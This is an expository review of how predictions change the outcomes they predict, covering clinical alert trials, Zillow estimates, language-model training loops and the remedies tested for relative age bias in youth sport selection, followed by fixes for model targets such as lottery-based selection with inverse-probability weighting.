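The clearest evidence of self-defeating predictions comes from a hospital trial. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. A model predicted each patient's risk of death from an ECG. In the intervention group, physicians received a report and a warning if that risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The difference came mainly from patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard of death (roughly, their death rate at any given time) was 31% lower with the warnings (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). These patients also received more intensive care.

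*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the trial assigned patients individually, so the same physician could treat patients from both groups. If physicians learned from the warnings and became more alert with all their patients, the trial may have understated the effect.

It did not involve retraining, but an example shows the likely effect of doing so. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of high-risk patient would die if their physicians received no warning, and 7% die when their physicians receive one. A model retrained on the 7% figure would be right for patients whose physicians receive warnings, but would underestimate the risk for those whose physicians do not.

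Another trial, CONCERN, tested an early warning system based on nurses' records and randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows*, the system reduced deaths by 35.6% and length of stay by 11.2%.

Hospitals that monitor only a predictive model's accuracy may abandon it because it helps doctors prevent the outcomes it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates this in a simulation based on a published model of patient records. The simulation assumed that doctors treated some of the patients the model flagged and that treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy dropped significantly, even though the model had not changed.

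The same effect could make a sepsis model seem to miss most cases. If a model flags 60 of 100 patients who would otherwise develop sepsis, and doctors prevent 40 of those 60 cases, then 60 of the 100 patients still develop it. The model flagged only 20 of these, so it appears to have missed 67%. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, also missed 67% of cases in an outside evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite. But a model that flags 60% of cases would produce that figure only if doctors prevented two thirds of the cases it flagged, so poor prediction is the more likely explanation for the Epic result.

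### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction can also lead doctors to withhold treatment that would have helped. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case mathematically, without patient data. In its main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

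With made-up numbers, and equally many patients of each kind:

| | Survival when everyone was treated | Survival under the new rule | Prediction after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The new rule causes 20 additional deaths per 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups have become easier to tell apart. The one sign of trouble is that the original model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, of whom only 20% now survive. Retraining removes that sign because the new model correctly predicts 20%, which gives the hospital even more reason to withhold treatment.

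van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in AUC can mean either harm or benefit, depending on what doctors did before. If they used to treat everyone and stop treating patients with a poor outlook, a rise means harm. If they used to treat nobody and start treating high-risk patients, a fall means benefit. They also prove that if a model's predicted probabilities match the actual rates both before and after deployment, using it made no difference to outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. These results assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or nobody, so they are a warning about monitoring, not an estimate of how often such harm occurs.

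*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get the machine and they die. After retraining, the estimate falls to 0%. If the technology improves, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some of these patients.

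This is entrenchment if the improvement would have raised their chance above 10%, because the original reason for excluding them no longer applies. It also resembles the hockey academy more than a dropout warning does, because the help goes to those predicted to do best.

There is less real evidence on the harmful case. Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research in which self-fulfilling decisions about resuscitation directly affected survival, but that is not evidence about a retrained model. Doctors also have prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. The conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy are therefore realistic, even though the published examples are mostly invented.

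### House prices on Zillow

The property website Zillow publishes an estimated value for about 104 million American homes. Sellers look at the estimate when they set an asking price, and Zillow uses asking and sale prices to calculate new estimates for that home and similar ones nearby.

Fu, Jin and Liu collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Better homes have both higher estimates and higher prices, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. The researchers therefore used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its formula and many estimates jumped. Sellers were unlikely to change their views about, say, the value of an extra bathroom at the same moment.

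A 1% higher Zillow estimate led sellers to ask 0.73% more, or 0.58% more when the analysis included only about a month on each side of each change. Buyers responded much less. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08%. The estimates also moved sharply towards asking prices as soon as a home went on the market, and Zillow confirms that it uses those prices.

The feedback reinforces the prediction, but Fu and colleagues conclude that errors don't last. In a simulation based on their estimates, disturbances faded because every response was smaller than the change that caused it, and because Zillow averages over many comparable homes. They checked this against March 2020, when the COVID-19 emergency declaration pushed prices up in some postal areas and down in others. The gaps disappeared within a few months.

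The averaging helps less if the formula makes the same error for a whole neighbourhood. In the worst case, new estimates would copy asking prices completely, and 73% of such an error would survive each cycle of sales. The error would then shrink to a tenth of its size within seven or eight cycles after its cause had gone. But while the cause lasted, feedback could multiply the error by up to 1/(1 − 0.73), or 3.7. The pandemic test shows that temporary disturbances fade, but it is weaker evidence about an error that Zillow's formula keeps producing.

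| Live system | Comparison | Effect | Prediction | Effect on later predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin high-risk label (Perdomo and colleagues) | Pupils on either side of a cut-off | Graduation up 4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) | Probably cancelled in part | Not measured |
| Georgia State advising (Liu and colleagues) | Randomised trial | Graduation up 7 points | Cancelled in part | Not measured |
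| ECG warnings (Lin and colleagues) | Randomised trial | Deaths down from 4.3% to 3.6% | Cancelled in part | Not measured |
| Zillow estimates (Fu and colleagues) | Sudden changes of formula | Asking price up 0.73% per 1% | Reinforced | Estimates follow asking prices |

The first three systems are meant to trigger help, so it isn't surprising that their feedback makes the predicted outcome less likely. This makes them a poor guide to systems that give opportunities to whoever already looks best. None of the four studies covers hiring or credit, or follows a model through several rounds of retraining on people its predictions had affected. Evidence on how such systems behave in the long run, including whether a bias outlives its cause, therefore still comes mostly from theory and simulation.

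### Language models that select their own training data

The second link is easier to create with language models, because developers can train a model on text that an earlier version wrote. Gao and colleagues point to several systems in which the current model helps generate and select the data for the next one. Their own test, a case of laboratory retraining, used a router, a small model that decides how a language model should respond to each question. The router's choices determine which responses the system samples, and the results of those responses then train the next router. The feedback was weak. If the formula for the gap between two groups applied here, the feedback would enlarge a distortion by only about 8%.

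That test doesn't reveal what happens when people repeatedly choose among a model's answers, but simple arithmetic shows why the selection rule matters. Suppose a language model writes half its answers in a confident style and half in a cautious one, and the two are equally accurate. In each round it writes pairs of answers, a judge picks one from each pair, and the developer trains the next model only on the winners. When the styles differ, the judge picks the confident answer 60% of the time. If p is the share of confident answers, and each new model reproduces the shares in its training data, then

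next p = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6.

The first term covers pairs in which both answers are confident, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of confident answers rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten. The judge's preference for confident answers stays at 60% throughout, but the share of cautious answers falls to 11%.

Suppose the developer notices the bias and replaces the judge with one who has no preference. The 0.6 becomes 0.5, and the formula reduces to next p = p. Apart from random variation, the share stays at 89% in every later round. This is full entrenchment, with feedback of exactly 1. An audit of the new judge would find no bias, just as an audit of a fair professional team would miss the children the academy had turned away.

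If half of each round's training data is fresh writing from people who use both styles equally, the share of confident answers settles at 55% under the biased judge. If only a tenth is, the share settles at 79%. Once the judge is neutral, the excess over 50% shrinks by half each round in the first case and by a tenth in the second.

Hiring could produce a similar loop if a language model screens applications and prefers model-written ones. To test for this preference, researchers would need to compare a person's and a model's versions of the same application, with the same facts in both. If the model's version added achievements or explained the experience more clearly, a preference for it might be justified. Even a sound test would measure only the screening model's preference, which corresponds to the judge's 60%, and not what a later screening model would learn from it.

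As with the academy, what the later screen learned would depend on its training target. If it were trained on the first screen's decisions, it would copy the preference for model-written applications. If it were trained on how well the accepted people later did their jobs, it could learn the opposite preference.

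## What happened when relative age remedies were tested

Telling selectors about the relative age effect doesn't seem to be enough to stop it, since the surplus of players born early in the selection year has not shrunk in leading soccer leagues as awareness has grown. Researchers have therefore tried changing what selectors see, how they score a performance, and how clubs group children. Most of the tests were small, and several took place only on paper.

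### Shirt numbers in order of age

The best-known experiment took place at PSV Eindhoven, one of the leading soccer clubs in the Netherlands. Mann and van Ginneken (2017), in *Age-ordered shirt numbering reduces the selection bias*, showed 25 of the club's scouts videos of two small matches between boys eligible for under-11 teams. The scouts ranked eight outfield players in each match by potential. One group didn't know the boys' ages, a second had a sheet with every boy's date of birth, and a third had the same sheet and also knew that the shirt numbers ran from oldest to youngest.

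Mann and van Ginneken calculated the correlation between each scout's ranking and the boys' ages. A ranking exactly from oldest to youngest would score 1, and one unrelated to age would score 0.

| What the scouts knew | Scouts | Average correlation with age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about age | 9 | 0.24 |
| Dates of birth | 8 | 0.19 |
| Dates of birth and the meaning of the shirt numbers | 8 | −0.01 |

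The third group differed significantly from both of the others (p = 0.013 and p = 0.042). Dates of birth alone made no detectable difference, even though the researchers had told every scout in the invitation that the study was about birth dates, and 22 of the 25 already knew of the relative age effect. A scout with a sheet of dates has to work out the players' age order and remember it while watching the game, whereas shirt numbers keep the order in view. The experiment can't show whether the simpler format or the constant reminder mattered more.

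The result is fragile because each group had only eight or nine scouts, all from one club. The head of youth scouting chose groups with similar experience but did not match them on skill. The scouts who were told that the shirts showed age order also knew the purpose of the study, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The scouts given dates of birth had a similar hint and did not respond to it, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

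Among only eight boys, age and real potential will usually be somewhat correlated by chance. Averaged over two matches, the typical size of that correlation is about 0.27. An unbiased scout with perfect judgement could therefore easily have scored 0.24 if the older boys in these videos happened to be the better prospects. The comparison between groups is still informative because all the scouts watched the same boys. It shows that the numbers changed the rankings, but not that the new rankings were more accurate.

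Zero correlation between ranking and age may not be the right target. In one match, the eight players came from a visiting academy, and four were born in Q1 and only one in Q4. The younger players had probably met a higher standard to get into the academy, so an unbiased ranking might well correlate negatively with age.

Mann and van Ginneken point out a flaw in their own method. Three boys born on 1 January, 2 January and 1 March would wear the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The second boy is only a day younger than the first, but he would appear to be halfway between the other two. They suggest leaving some numbers unused to represent larger gaps, or using numbers that stand for a birth month or quarter.

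A one-off ranking also differs from most real selection. According to *The Royal Netherlands Football Association (KNVB) relative age solutions project*, Dutch clubs usually judge players over many training sessions and matches, so the boys would have to keep the same numbers throughout.

### Labels that failed or went too far

*Age-ordered shirt numbering in youth ice hockey*, the closest repeat of the PSV experiment, did not confirm its result. In this Canadian study, 27 hockey scouts watched a 60-minute showcase game between elite under-13 players and then ranked them. As in the PSV experiment, one group of scouts had no age information, one had the players' dates of birth, and one had shirt numbers ordered by age. The preliminary results suggest that the numbers might reinforce the preference for older players. However, the abstract gives no correlations, and groups of about nine scouts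 are so small that a difference between them could easily be misleading.

A larger Swiss trial used numbers to show physical maturity instead of age. Lüdin, Donath and colleagues (2022), in *Player-labelling as a solution to overcome maturation selection biases in youth football*, randomly divided 83 trained scouts into two groups. Both groups watched online videos of two under-11 tournaments with 12 boys in each. The boys wore numbers from 1 (most mature) to 12 (least mature), but only one group of scouts knew what the numbers meant.

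Lüdin and colleagues estimated maturity with a formula that predicts a boy's adult height from his current height, weight and parents' heights. A boy who has reached 84% of his predicted adult height counts as more mature than one who has reached 78%. The informed scouts saw these percentages as well as the numbers, so uneven gaps between the boys should have misled them less than in the Dutch experiment.

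The 40 uninformed scouts' rankings had an average correlation of −0.01 with maturity, so they showed no preference for early maturers. The 43 informed scouts averaged −0.16, so they tended to rank the less mature boys higher. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.012). The labels seem to have created a bias against early maturers, when there was no visible bias in their favor to correct.

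This trial was better designed than the Dutch one. The invitation didn't reveal the trial's purpose, and the researchers collected the uninformed scouts' rankings before giving the informed scouts access to the videos. But the informed scouts could still guess the purpose once they learned what the numbers meant. With only 24 players, chance could also have hidden a real bias among the uninformed scouts, for example if the late maturers in these tournaments happened to be the better players.

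Lüdin and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the lack of bias. The boys had reached 77% to 85% of their predicted adult height, and puberty usually begins at about 85%, so most had not started the growth spurt that makes early maturers so much bigger and stronger. The labels drew attention to a difference that hardly affected performance yet. Lüdin and colleagues recommend checking whether selectors are biased at a given age before using labels to correct the bias.

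In both soccer experiments, the labels moved the rankings by a similar amount, about 0.2 in the Netherlands and 0.15 in Switzerland. The Dutch scouts' bias may have ended up near zero simply because it was originally about as large as the shift. Scouts who know that one boy is older still have to guess how much to correct, because they don't know how much of his advantage comes from age or how much they have already allowed for it.

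### Adjusting times for age

In sports with a stopwatch, researchers can estimate that size from data. Romann and Cobley (2015), in *Relative Age Effects in Athletic Sprinting and Corrective Adjustments*, used the best 60-metre times of 7,761 Swiss boys aged 8 to 15 from the 2013 season. For each year of age, they fitted a straight line through the boys' ages and times. The line for eight-year-olds was

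expected time = 19.649 − 1.036 × age,

with time in seconds and age in years. A boy who is almost a year older than another eight-year-old should therefore be about 1.04 seconds faster, which is about 10% of his time. Divided by 365, this comes to 2.84 milliseconds a day.

The *corrective adjustment* takes 2.84 milliseconds off an eight-year-old's time for each day between 1 January and his birthday. Suppose a boy born on 1 July runs 10.90 seconds. His birthday is 181 days after 1 January, so his time drops by 181 × 0.00284, or 0.51 seconds, to 10.39. He now ranks ahead of a boy born on 1 January who runs 10.50 and gets no reduction. This is the same kind of correction as subtracting 0.5 from the older children's scores in the academy example.

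The change in the rankings was large. Of the fastest 10% of ten-year-olds, 40.5% were born in Q1 and 6.3% in Q4, an odds ratio of 6.27 compared with Swiss births. After the adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.77). (A table in the same paper gives 3.84 for the unadjusted times, apparently because it compares the fastest boys with all ten-year-old sprinters instead of all births.)

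This success was close to guaranteed, because Romann and Cobley fitted the lines to the same boys whose times they adjusted, and subtracting a fitted line always leaves times with no straight-line relationship to age in those data. However, lines fitted to all the boys also removed the effect among the fastest, so the age advantage must be roughly similar for fast and average runners. A stronger test would apply lines fitted to one season's times to another season's. Sweeney and colleagues describe an Australian study of swimmers that used several years of results as its reference, and the effect disappeared from the adjusted times there too.

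The lines also depend on which boys raced. Of all the ten-year-old sprinters, 30.4% were born in Q1 and 18.3% in Q4. Adjusted results still leave out the boys who never entered. If slower late-born boys are especially likely to stay away, those who do race are faster than late-born boys in general, and the line understates the advantage of being older.

French researchers applied the idea to far more data. Difernand, De Larochelambert and colleagues (2023), in *Corrective adjustment methods for relative age effects on French young swimmers’ performances*, analysed 5.3 million performances by swimmers aged 10 to 18. They adjusted each time to the swimmer's next birthday:

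adjusted time = recorded time − c × m,

where m is the number of days until that birthday and c is the average improvement per day, in seconds. For ten-year-old boys in the 50-metre freestyle, c is about 0.011. A boy who swims 40.0 seconds with 100 days to go would therefore get an adjusted time of 38.9. By counting from the day of the race, the method also allows for races at different times of year, whereas the Swiss adjustment depends only on the birthday.

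Difernand and colleagues then checked the method against later performances. For swimmers who had raced twice at the same age in years, at least six months apart, they used each swimmer's first time to predict the second. For ten-year-olds, the average prediction was 39.47 seconds and the average second time was 39.06. For eleven-year-olds, the figures were 35.15 and 35.05. In five of the six age groups, the predictions and the second times did not differ significantly. This is better evidence than the Swiss result, because the swimmers could have improved by much more or much less than the formula predicted.

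The check concerns averages, though, and selectors choose individuals. Of the ten fastest boys at each age in the 50-metre freestyle, only two ten-year-olds, two eleven-year-olds and three twelve-year-olds were still in their age group's top ten after the adjustment. Because the adjustment changes the rankings so much, c needs to be accurate. A ten-year-old who has just had his birthday gets a reduction of about 4 seconds, so a 10% error in c would change his adjusted time by 0.4 seconds. Difernand and colleagues did not test whether the boys in the new top ten became better adult swimmers than those they replaced.

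An average correction also treats everyone with the same birthday alike. In the Swiss sprints, age explained only 14% of the variation in eight-year-olds' times and even less among older boys. Sweeney and colleagues doubt that the method would work in team sports, where performance depends on team-mates, opponents and tactics. A club could adjust a soccer player's sprint time for his age, but it would have no obvious formula for adjusting an assessment of his passing decisions.

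### Moving up on a birthday

Other remedies change whom a child plays against. England Squash, the sport's governing body, uses *birthday-banding*, in which players move up an age group on their own birthday instead of all moving on the same date, so every player is among the youngest in a group for part of the year and among the oldest for another part. This works only if recruitment continues all year. If scouts held one trial every September, the players with birthdays just after the trial would always be the oldest in their groups that day, and the trial date would act as a new cut-off.

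In *“Birthday-Banding” as a Strategy to Moderate the Relative Age Effect*, Kelly, Jackson and colleagues (2020) counted how many of 328 players in England Squash's talent programme were born in each quarter of the year, starting from 1 September as English schools do.

| Level | Players | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regional squads | 250 | 57 | 65 | 70 | 58 |
| National development squads | 52 | 7 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
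| Academy and senior team | 26 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 7 |

None of these distributions differed significantly from the national distribution of births. By contrast, a study of German youth tennis that Kelly and colleagues cite found that 70.2% of the boys selected at national level were born in the first half of the year. In the English regional squash squads, the share was 48.8%.

The study doesn't establish that birthday-banding caused the difference, because it had no control group and no figures from before the policy began. Squash is also a smaller sport than tennis, and the same bias produces a smaller skew when fewer players compete for each place. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the policy's effect from influences like these.

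The data on senior players provide almost no evidence about the policy. The players were about 30 years old on average, and England Squash had introduced birthday-banding only seven years earlier, when most of them were already adults. The regional squads are more relevant, but their odds ratio of 1.00 has a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.66. That range includes the pooled figure of 1.25 for girls' and women's sport, so the study could have missed an ordinary relative age effect.

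### Groups based on height and maturity

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Helsen, Thomis and colleagues, 2021) describes a Belgian proposal to place players by both age and height. The method starts with the age at which an average Belgian boy is as tall as the player. This gives the player a *developmental birth date*, which is earlier than his real one if he is tall for his age and later if he is short. Clubs would choose his age group using the midpoint between the two dates, called his allocation date. For example, a boy of nine who is as tall as an average boy of seven years and ten months would count as eight years and five months old and play in the under-9s instead of the under-10s.

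Helsen and colleagues applied this remedy to 302 boys in two Belgian academies. The share in Q1 fell from 41.4% to 26.5%, and the share in Q4 rose from 14.9% to 24.2%. They write that the relative age effect "completely disappeared".

But the second set of figures counts allocation dates, not birthdays. In one age group, a boy born on 2 January 2009 was 135.1 cm tall and received an allocation date of 29 November 2009, which moved him from Q1 to Q4. A boy born on 21 October 2009 was 149.0 cm tall and received the date 22 February 2009, which moved him from Q4 to Q1. Height varies so much among boys of the same age that the allocation dates would spread fairly evenly across the year even if nearly all the boys had early birthdays. The two academies still had the same 302 players, 41.4% of them born in Q1.

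According to the calculation, nearly half the boys (47%) would change age group, with slightly more moving up than down. The average height gap between the tallest and shortest boys in a group would fall from 24.0 to 12.4 cm, while the average age gap would rise from 0.8 to 1.9 years. In one under-11 group, the oldest boy would be 134.0 cm tall, and the youngest, almost three years younger, would be 147.5 cm.

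*Leveling the Playing Field* (2022), a British follow-up with the same main title, produced similar results with 812 players from the academies of 23 professional clubs. The share in Q1 fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, with the second figure again based on allocation dates. The average height gap fell from 40.3 to 23.7 cm, while the average age gap rose from 1.8 to 3.9 years. The researchers excluded 191 of the original 1,003 players, apparently most of them because their measurements fell outside the normal growth curves. They may therefore have left out some of the unusually tall or short boys for whom the choice of group matters most.

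Neither study moved any players into new groups. To find out whether the method reduces the relative age effect, clubs would have to play in the new groups for several years and then check the actual birth dates of the boys they recruited. Height is also a rough guide to development, since a boy may be tall because his parents are tall rather than because he matured early. Such a boy would spend his childhood playing against older opponents without the early maturity to compensate.

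*Bio-banding* groups players by maturity alone, usually measured as a percentage of predicted adult height. It is meant to help late maturers, and according to the Dutch project, nobody has tested its effect on relative age. A Swedish experiment, *A pilot study on bio-banding in male youth ice hockey* (Lindholm, Niklasson and colleagues, 2024), gives some reason for caution. In it, 69 boys from an elite club's under-13 and under-14 teams played games in their usual age groups on one day, and on another in two groups split at about 87.5% of predicted adult height.

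Lindholm and colleagues randomly assigned 29 coaches to watch videos of either the age-group games or the bio-banded ones. Each coach picked seven players from each game that he would admit to a hockey school. The players picked from the bio-banded games were on average about two and a half months (0.21 years) older than those picked from the age-group games.

This makes sense if the older boys in a bio-banded game are no more mature than the others but have played hockey for longer. Part of the difference also arises because a coach who must pick seven boys from each year group can't raise the average age by much, while one who picks from mixed-year games can. Either way, matching players by maturity did not help the younger ones.

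Coaches also showed little bias towards early maturers for bio-banding to correct. In both formats, they tended to prefer smaller boys who were maturing later. The boys found some benefits. Those who faced more mature opponents than usual found the games more demanding, and those who faced less mature opponents took more of a leading role. None of the groups felt that the risk of injury had increased.

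### Quotas and other untested rules

A *quota* would require a team to take a minimum number of players from each birth quarter or each half of the year. It is probably the most direct remedy, but nobody has evaluated it for relative age. The Belgian soccer federation has announced quotas only for its elite academy teams, partly to limit the work of checking every squad. If those academies publish data on their players' later careers, they could provide the first evidence.

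A quota for each birth quarter would leave an age gap of up to three months within each quarter, so children born at the start of a quarter would keep a small advantage over those born at its end. A quota for each half-year would leave a gap of up to six months.

Another proposal caps a team's average age instead of every player's age, so that a club could balance a few older players with younger ones. Stoke City, an English professional club, has tried this by mixing its under-9s to under-12s. Its staff reported that the older boys took on leadership roles, but no one has studied the results. Letting late-born players *play down* in a younger group is also untested. Dutch rules allow it only for players aged 13 to 17 whose maturation is severely delayed, and some experts worry that children would see it as a demotion.

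Nine-month age groups would change who is oldest from one group to the next, since nine months don't fit evenly into a year. Moving the cut-off date by three months every season would have a similar effect. By contrast, changing the date once in Belgium only passed the advantage to children with other birthdays.

### What experts expect to work

The Dutch football association asked the public for remedies in 2021 and received 143 usable proposals. Project researchers sorted them into 13 kinds, none of them new. The most common were changing the width of age groups (25 proposals) and rotating the cut-off date (23). The researchers counted only two of the 13 that had been tested in soccer, age-ordered shirt numbers and developmental birth dates. The test of developmental birth dates was a calculation, so only the shirt numbers had affected anyone's judgement of a player.

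In the second part of *The Royal Netherlands Football Association (KNVB) relative age solutions project*, 15 researchers and practitioners rated each kind of remedy from 1 to 9, first for how well it would reduce relative age effects and then for how feasible it would be. The last column of the table adds what the tests have covered so far.

| Remedy | Expected effectiveness | Expected feasibility | Tests |
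| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate the cut-off date | 6.2 | 4.6 | Birthday-banding in squash, without a control group |
| Group by maturity or size instead of age | 6.1 | 4.4 | Bio-banding, but not for its effect on relative age |
| Group by real and developmental birth date | 5.9 | 5.2 | Calculations only |
| Change the width of age groups | 5.8 | 4.8 | None in soccer |
| Test skills objectively | 5.8 | 4.1 | None in soccer |
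| Cap the team's average age | 5.7 | 4.8 | None in soccer |
| Let players play down | 5.4 | 5.6 | None in soccer |
| Delay selection | 5.4 | 4.9 | None in soccer |
| Adjust scores for age | 5.4 | 4.5 | Recalculated times in sprinting and swimming |
| Show selectors the players' relative ages | 5.2 | 6.7 | Small experiments with conflicting results |
| Set quotas by birth quarter | 4.9 | 5.6 | None in soccer |
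| Teach coaches about relative age | 4.5 | 6.1 | None in soccer |
| Move the cut-off date once | 3.6 | 5.3 | The advantage moved to other birthdays |

The experts judged rotating the cut-off date to be the most effective remedy and showing selectors the players' relative ages to be the most feasible. In general, they expected the more effective remedies to be harder to introduce.

These ratings are opinions about what would happen, and the experts often disagreed. The project measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was −0.03 for the effectiveness of rotating cut-offs and 0.15 for the feasibility of age cues. Alpha can be low because experts gave similar ratings to every question, but the ratings for most remedies had a standard deviation of about two points on the nine-point scale, so a half-point gap between two remedies means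 little. Three of the 15 experts did not complete the feasibility round.

The ratings are not independent of the experiments either. The panel drew on people who had written or spoken publicly about relative age, so many of them probably knew the PSV result, and the project gave them summaries of each remedy. One panel member called age cues "very promising" but wanted the findings replicated elsewhere, which was sensible given the hockey and Swiss results.

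### Equal birth quarters and better selection

In nearly all of these studies, a remedy counts as successful if it evens out selection across birth quarters or removes the correlation with age. Neither result proves that selectors have become better at finding talent. In the academy example, the biased coach filled 2,255 places with children whose mean talent was 1.65. A lottery would give half the places to each age group, but the mean talent would be 0. A quota that reserved half the places for each group and let the coach choose within each group would give a mean talent of 1.70.

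The quota does so well in the example because equal numbers of older and younger children apply, both groups have the same range of talent, and the coach ranks children correctly within each group. Real applicants may differ. If a Swiss sprint squad took equal numbers from every quarter, it would accept a larger share of Q4 entrants than of Q1 entrants, because fewer Q4 boys enter. That would be right if the Q4 entrants were better on average, but if they were equally talented, the squad would be setting them a lower standard.

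Sweeney and colleagues similarly object that these remedies assume birth quarters are unevenly represented because of biased decisions, when experience, motivation and many other influences also play a part. A rule based only on birth date can stop a coach from responding to what a particular child needs. They also find no long-term evidence that age-ordered numbers, maturity labels or quotas improve talent development.

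A fairer test would compare the adult performance of the players a remedy lets in with that of the players it displaces. The difference could be hard to detect, since in the academy example it is only a quarter of a standard deviation. If adult results vary by one standard deviation for reasons other than talent, a study would need about 250 players in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Both groups would also need the same coaching.

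## Changing the data and the target of a learned model

A model's developer can use records to estimate how much to allow for a child's age. They can also change what the model predicts, whose outcomes it learns from and how many people it picks from each group. Whether any of this helps depends on where the distortion entered the data.

### Adding the birth date

The researchers who built the Yunnan soccer model suggested giving future models each child's birth quarter. To see what that does, suppose the academy's coach gives every applicant a mark. The mark is the child's score, which already contains the older children's advantage of 0.5, plus another 0.3 for older children because the coach likes early birthdays. A model trained on these marks, with score and age group as features, learns

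predicted mark = score + 0.3 × older,

where "older" is 1 for an older child and 0 for a younger one. The model now describes the coach's bias precisely, and ranking applicants by its predictions reproduces the coach's list.

The bonus disappears if the analyst keeps this formula but enters the same value of "older" for every applicant. This works better than deleting the column, which leaves part of the bonus in place. But using the same value removes only 0.3 of the total bias of 0.8, because the other 0.5 is in the score itself.

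Entering a common value can also increase the bias. Suppose a second coach allows for age, but not enough, so the marks favour older children by 0.3 instead of 0.5. The fitted formula is then score − 0.2 × older, which looks like a prejudice against older children. Entering a common value removes the coach's partial correction and raises the bias back to 0.5.

If the target is talent itself, the correct formula is score − 0.5 × older, and the analyst must enter each child's real age group. The analyst should therefore hold birth date constant where it distorted the target, and use its real value where it distorted the features. An analyst can't tell from an archive of marks and scores which of these happened.

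Neither version corrects for earlier selection. If academy training has added 0.5 to an older boy's score by age fourteen, he will still be 0.5 ahead of an equally talented boy who never got a place, whatever the analyst enters for age. A column for academy membership would help only if someone had a sound estimate of what the training added.

The relative age trials support the same conclusion. Giving scouts dates of birth alone made no detectable difference to their rankings, but adjusting sprint and swimming times to a common age removed the relatively older athletes' advantage.

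### A later or more direct target

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) had to choose a target for models that screen job applications at a large American company. Two common targets are whether recruiters interviewed an applicant and whether the applicant was eventually hired, with everyone who never got an interview counted as a failure. Li and colleagues rejected both because using either one conflates a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. Their main models instead predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept a job offer after an interview.

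An offer is still a decision, this time by the hiring team. Job performance would be closer to what a company wants, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating.

An academy that measures adult ability has to wait longer for results. A nine-year-old takes sixteen years to reach twenty-five, and by then the coaches, the training and perhaps the cut-off date have changed. Measuring players at a younger age gives results sooner, but those results reflect more of the original age gap. The table uses made-up numbers to compare an older boy who got into the academy with an equally talented younger boy who didn't.

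| Training target | Age advantage remaining | Added by the academy | Older boy's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability at 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ability at 14 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ability at 25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, using later targets brings no improvement, because it replaces an advantage that came from the birth date with one that came from being selected.

A model could instead predict what a place would add, Y(1) − Y(0). That requires comparable people with and without a place, and users who will act on the result. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot, published in 2009, in which some employment caseworkers received a tool that suggested the programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

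No relative age trial has tested a change of target. The nearest proposal in youth soccer is to delay selection, which is also untested.

### Places by lottery

A better target doesn't supply outcomes for people the model rejects, and retraining without those outcomes can make the distortion worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay a loan. The lender's model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for one type of applicant, a tenth of the total, and lowers it for everyone else. If the first model rates that type even slightly higher, the lender lends only to them and sees only repayments. Retraining then widens the gap to its maximum, whereas retraining on everyone's outcomes would have removed it.

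No applicant in this example reacts to the model, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure. The one-number model is contrived. A more flexible model could learn that one type repaid without having to lower its estimate for the other, but it would still have no data that could raise that estimate.

The remedy is to select some people whom the model would reject:

1. Rank the applicants with the current model and give most places to those at the top.
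2. Fill the remaining places by lottery among the others.
3. Record each person's chance of selection.
4. When outcomes arrive, divide each selected person's contribution to the training loss by that chance, and retrain.

The division in step 4 is *inverse-probability weighting*. Suppose 1,000 children apply. The academy takes the top 100 for certain and picks 30 of the other 900 by lottery, giving each of them a 1 in 30 chance. Later, 60 of the 100 and 6 of the 30 turn out to be good players. A simple count gives 66 out of 130, or 51%. With weights, each child picked by lottery counts as 30 applicants, so the estimate is 60 + (6 × 30) = 240 good players per 1,000, or 24%.

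The weights are correct because the academy set the chances of selection itself. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a precise estimate otherwise requires that no unrecorded information affected selection and that every kind of case had a real chance of being selected. A lottery open to everyone meets both conditions.

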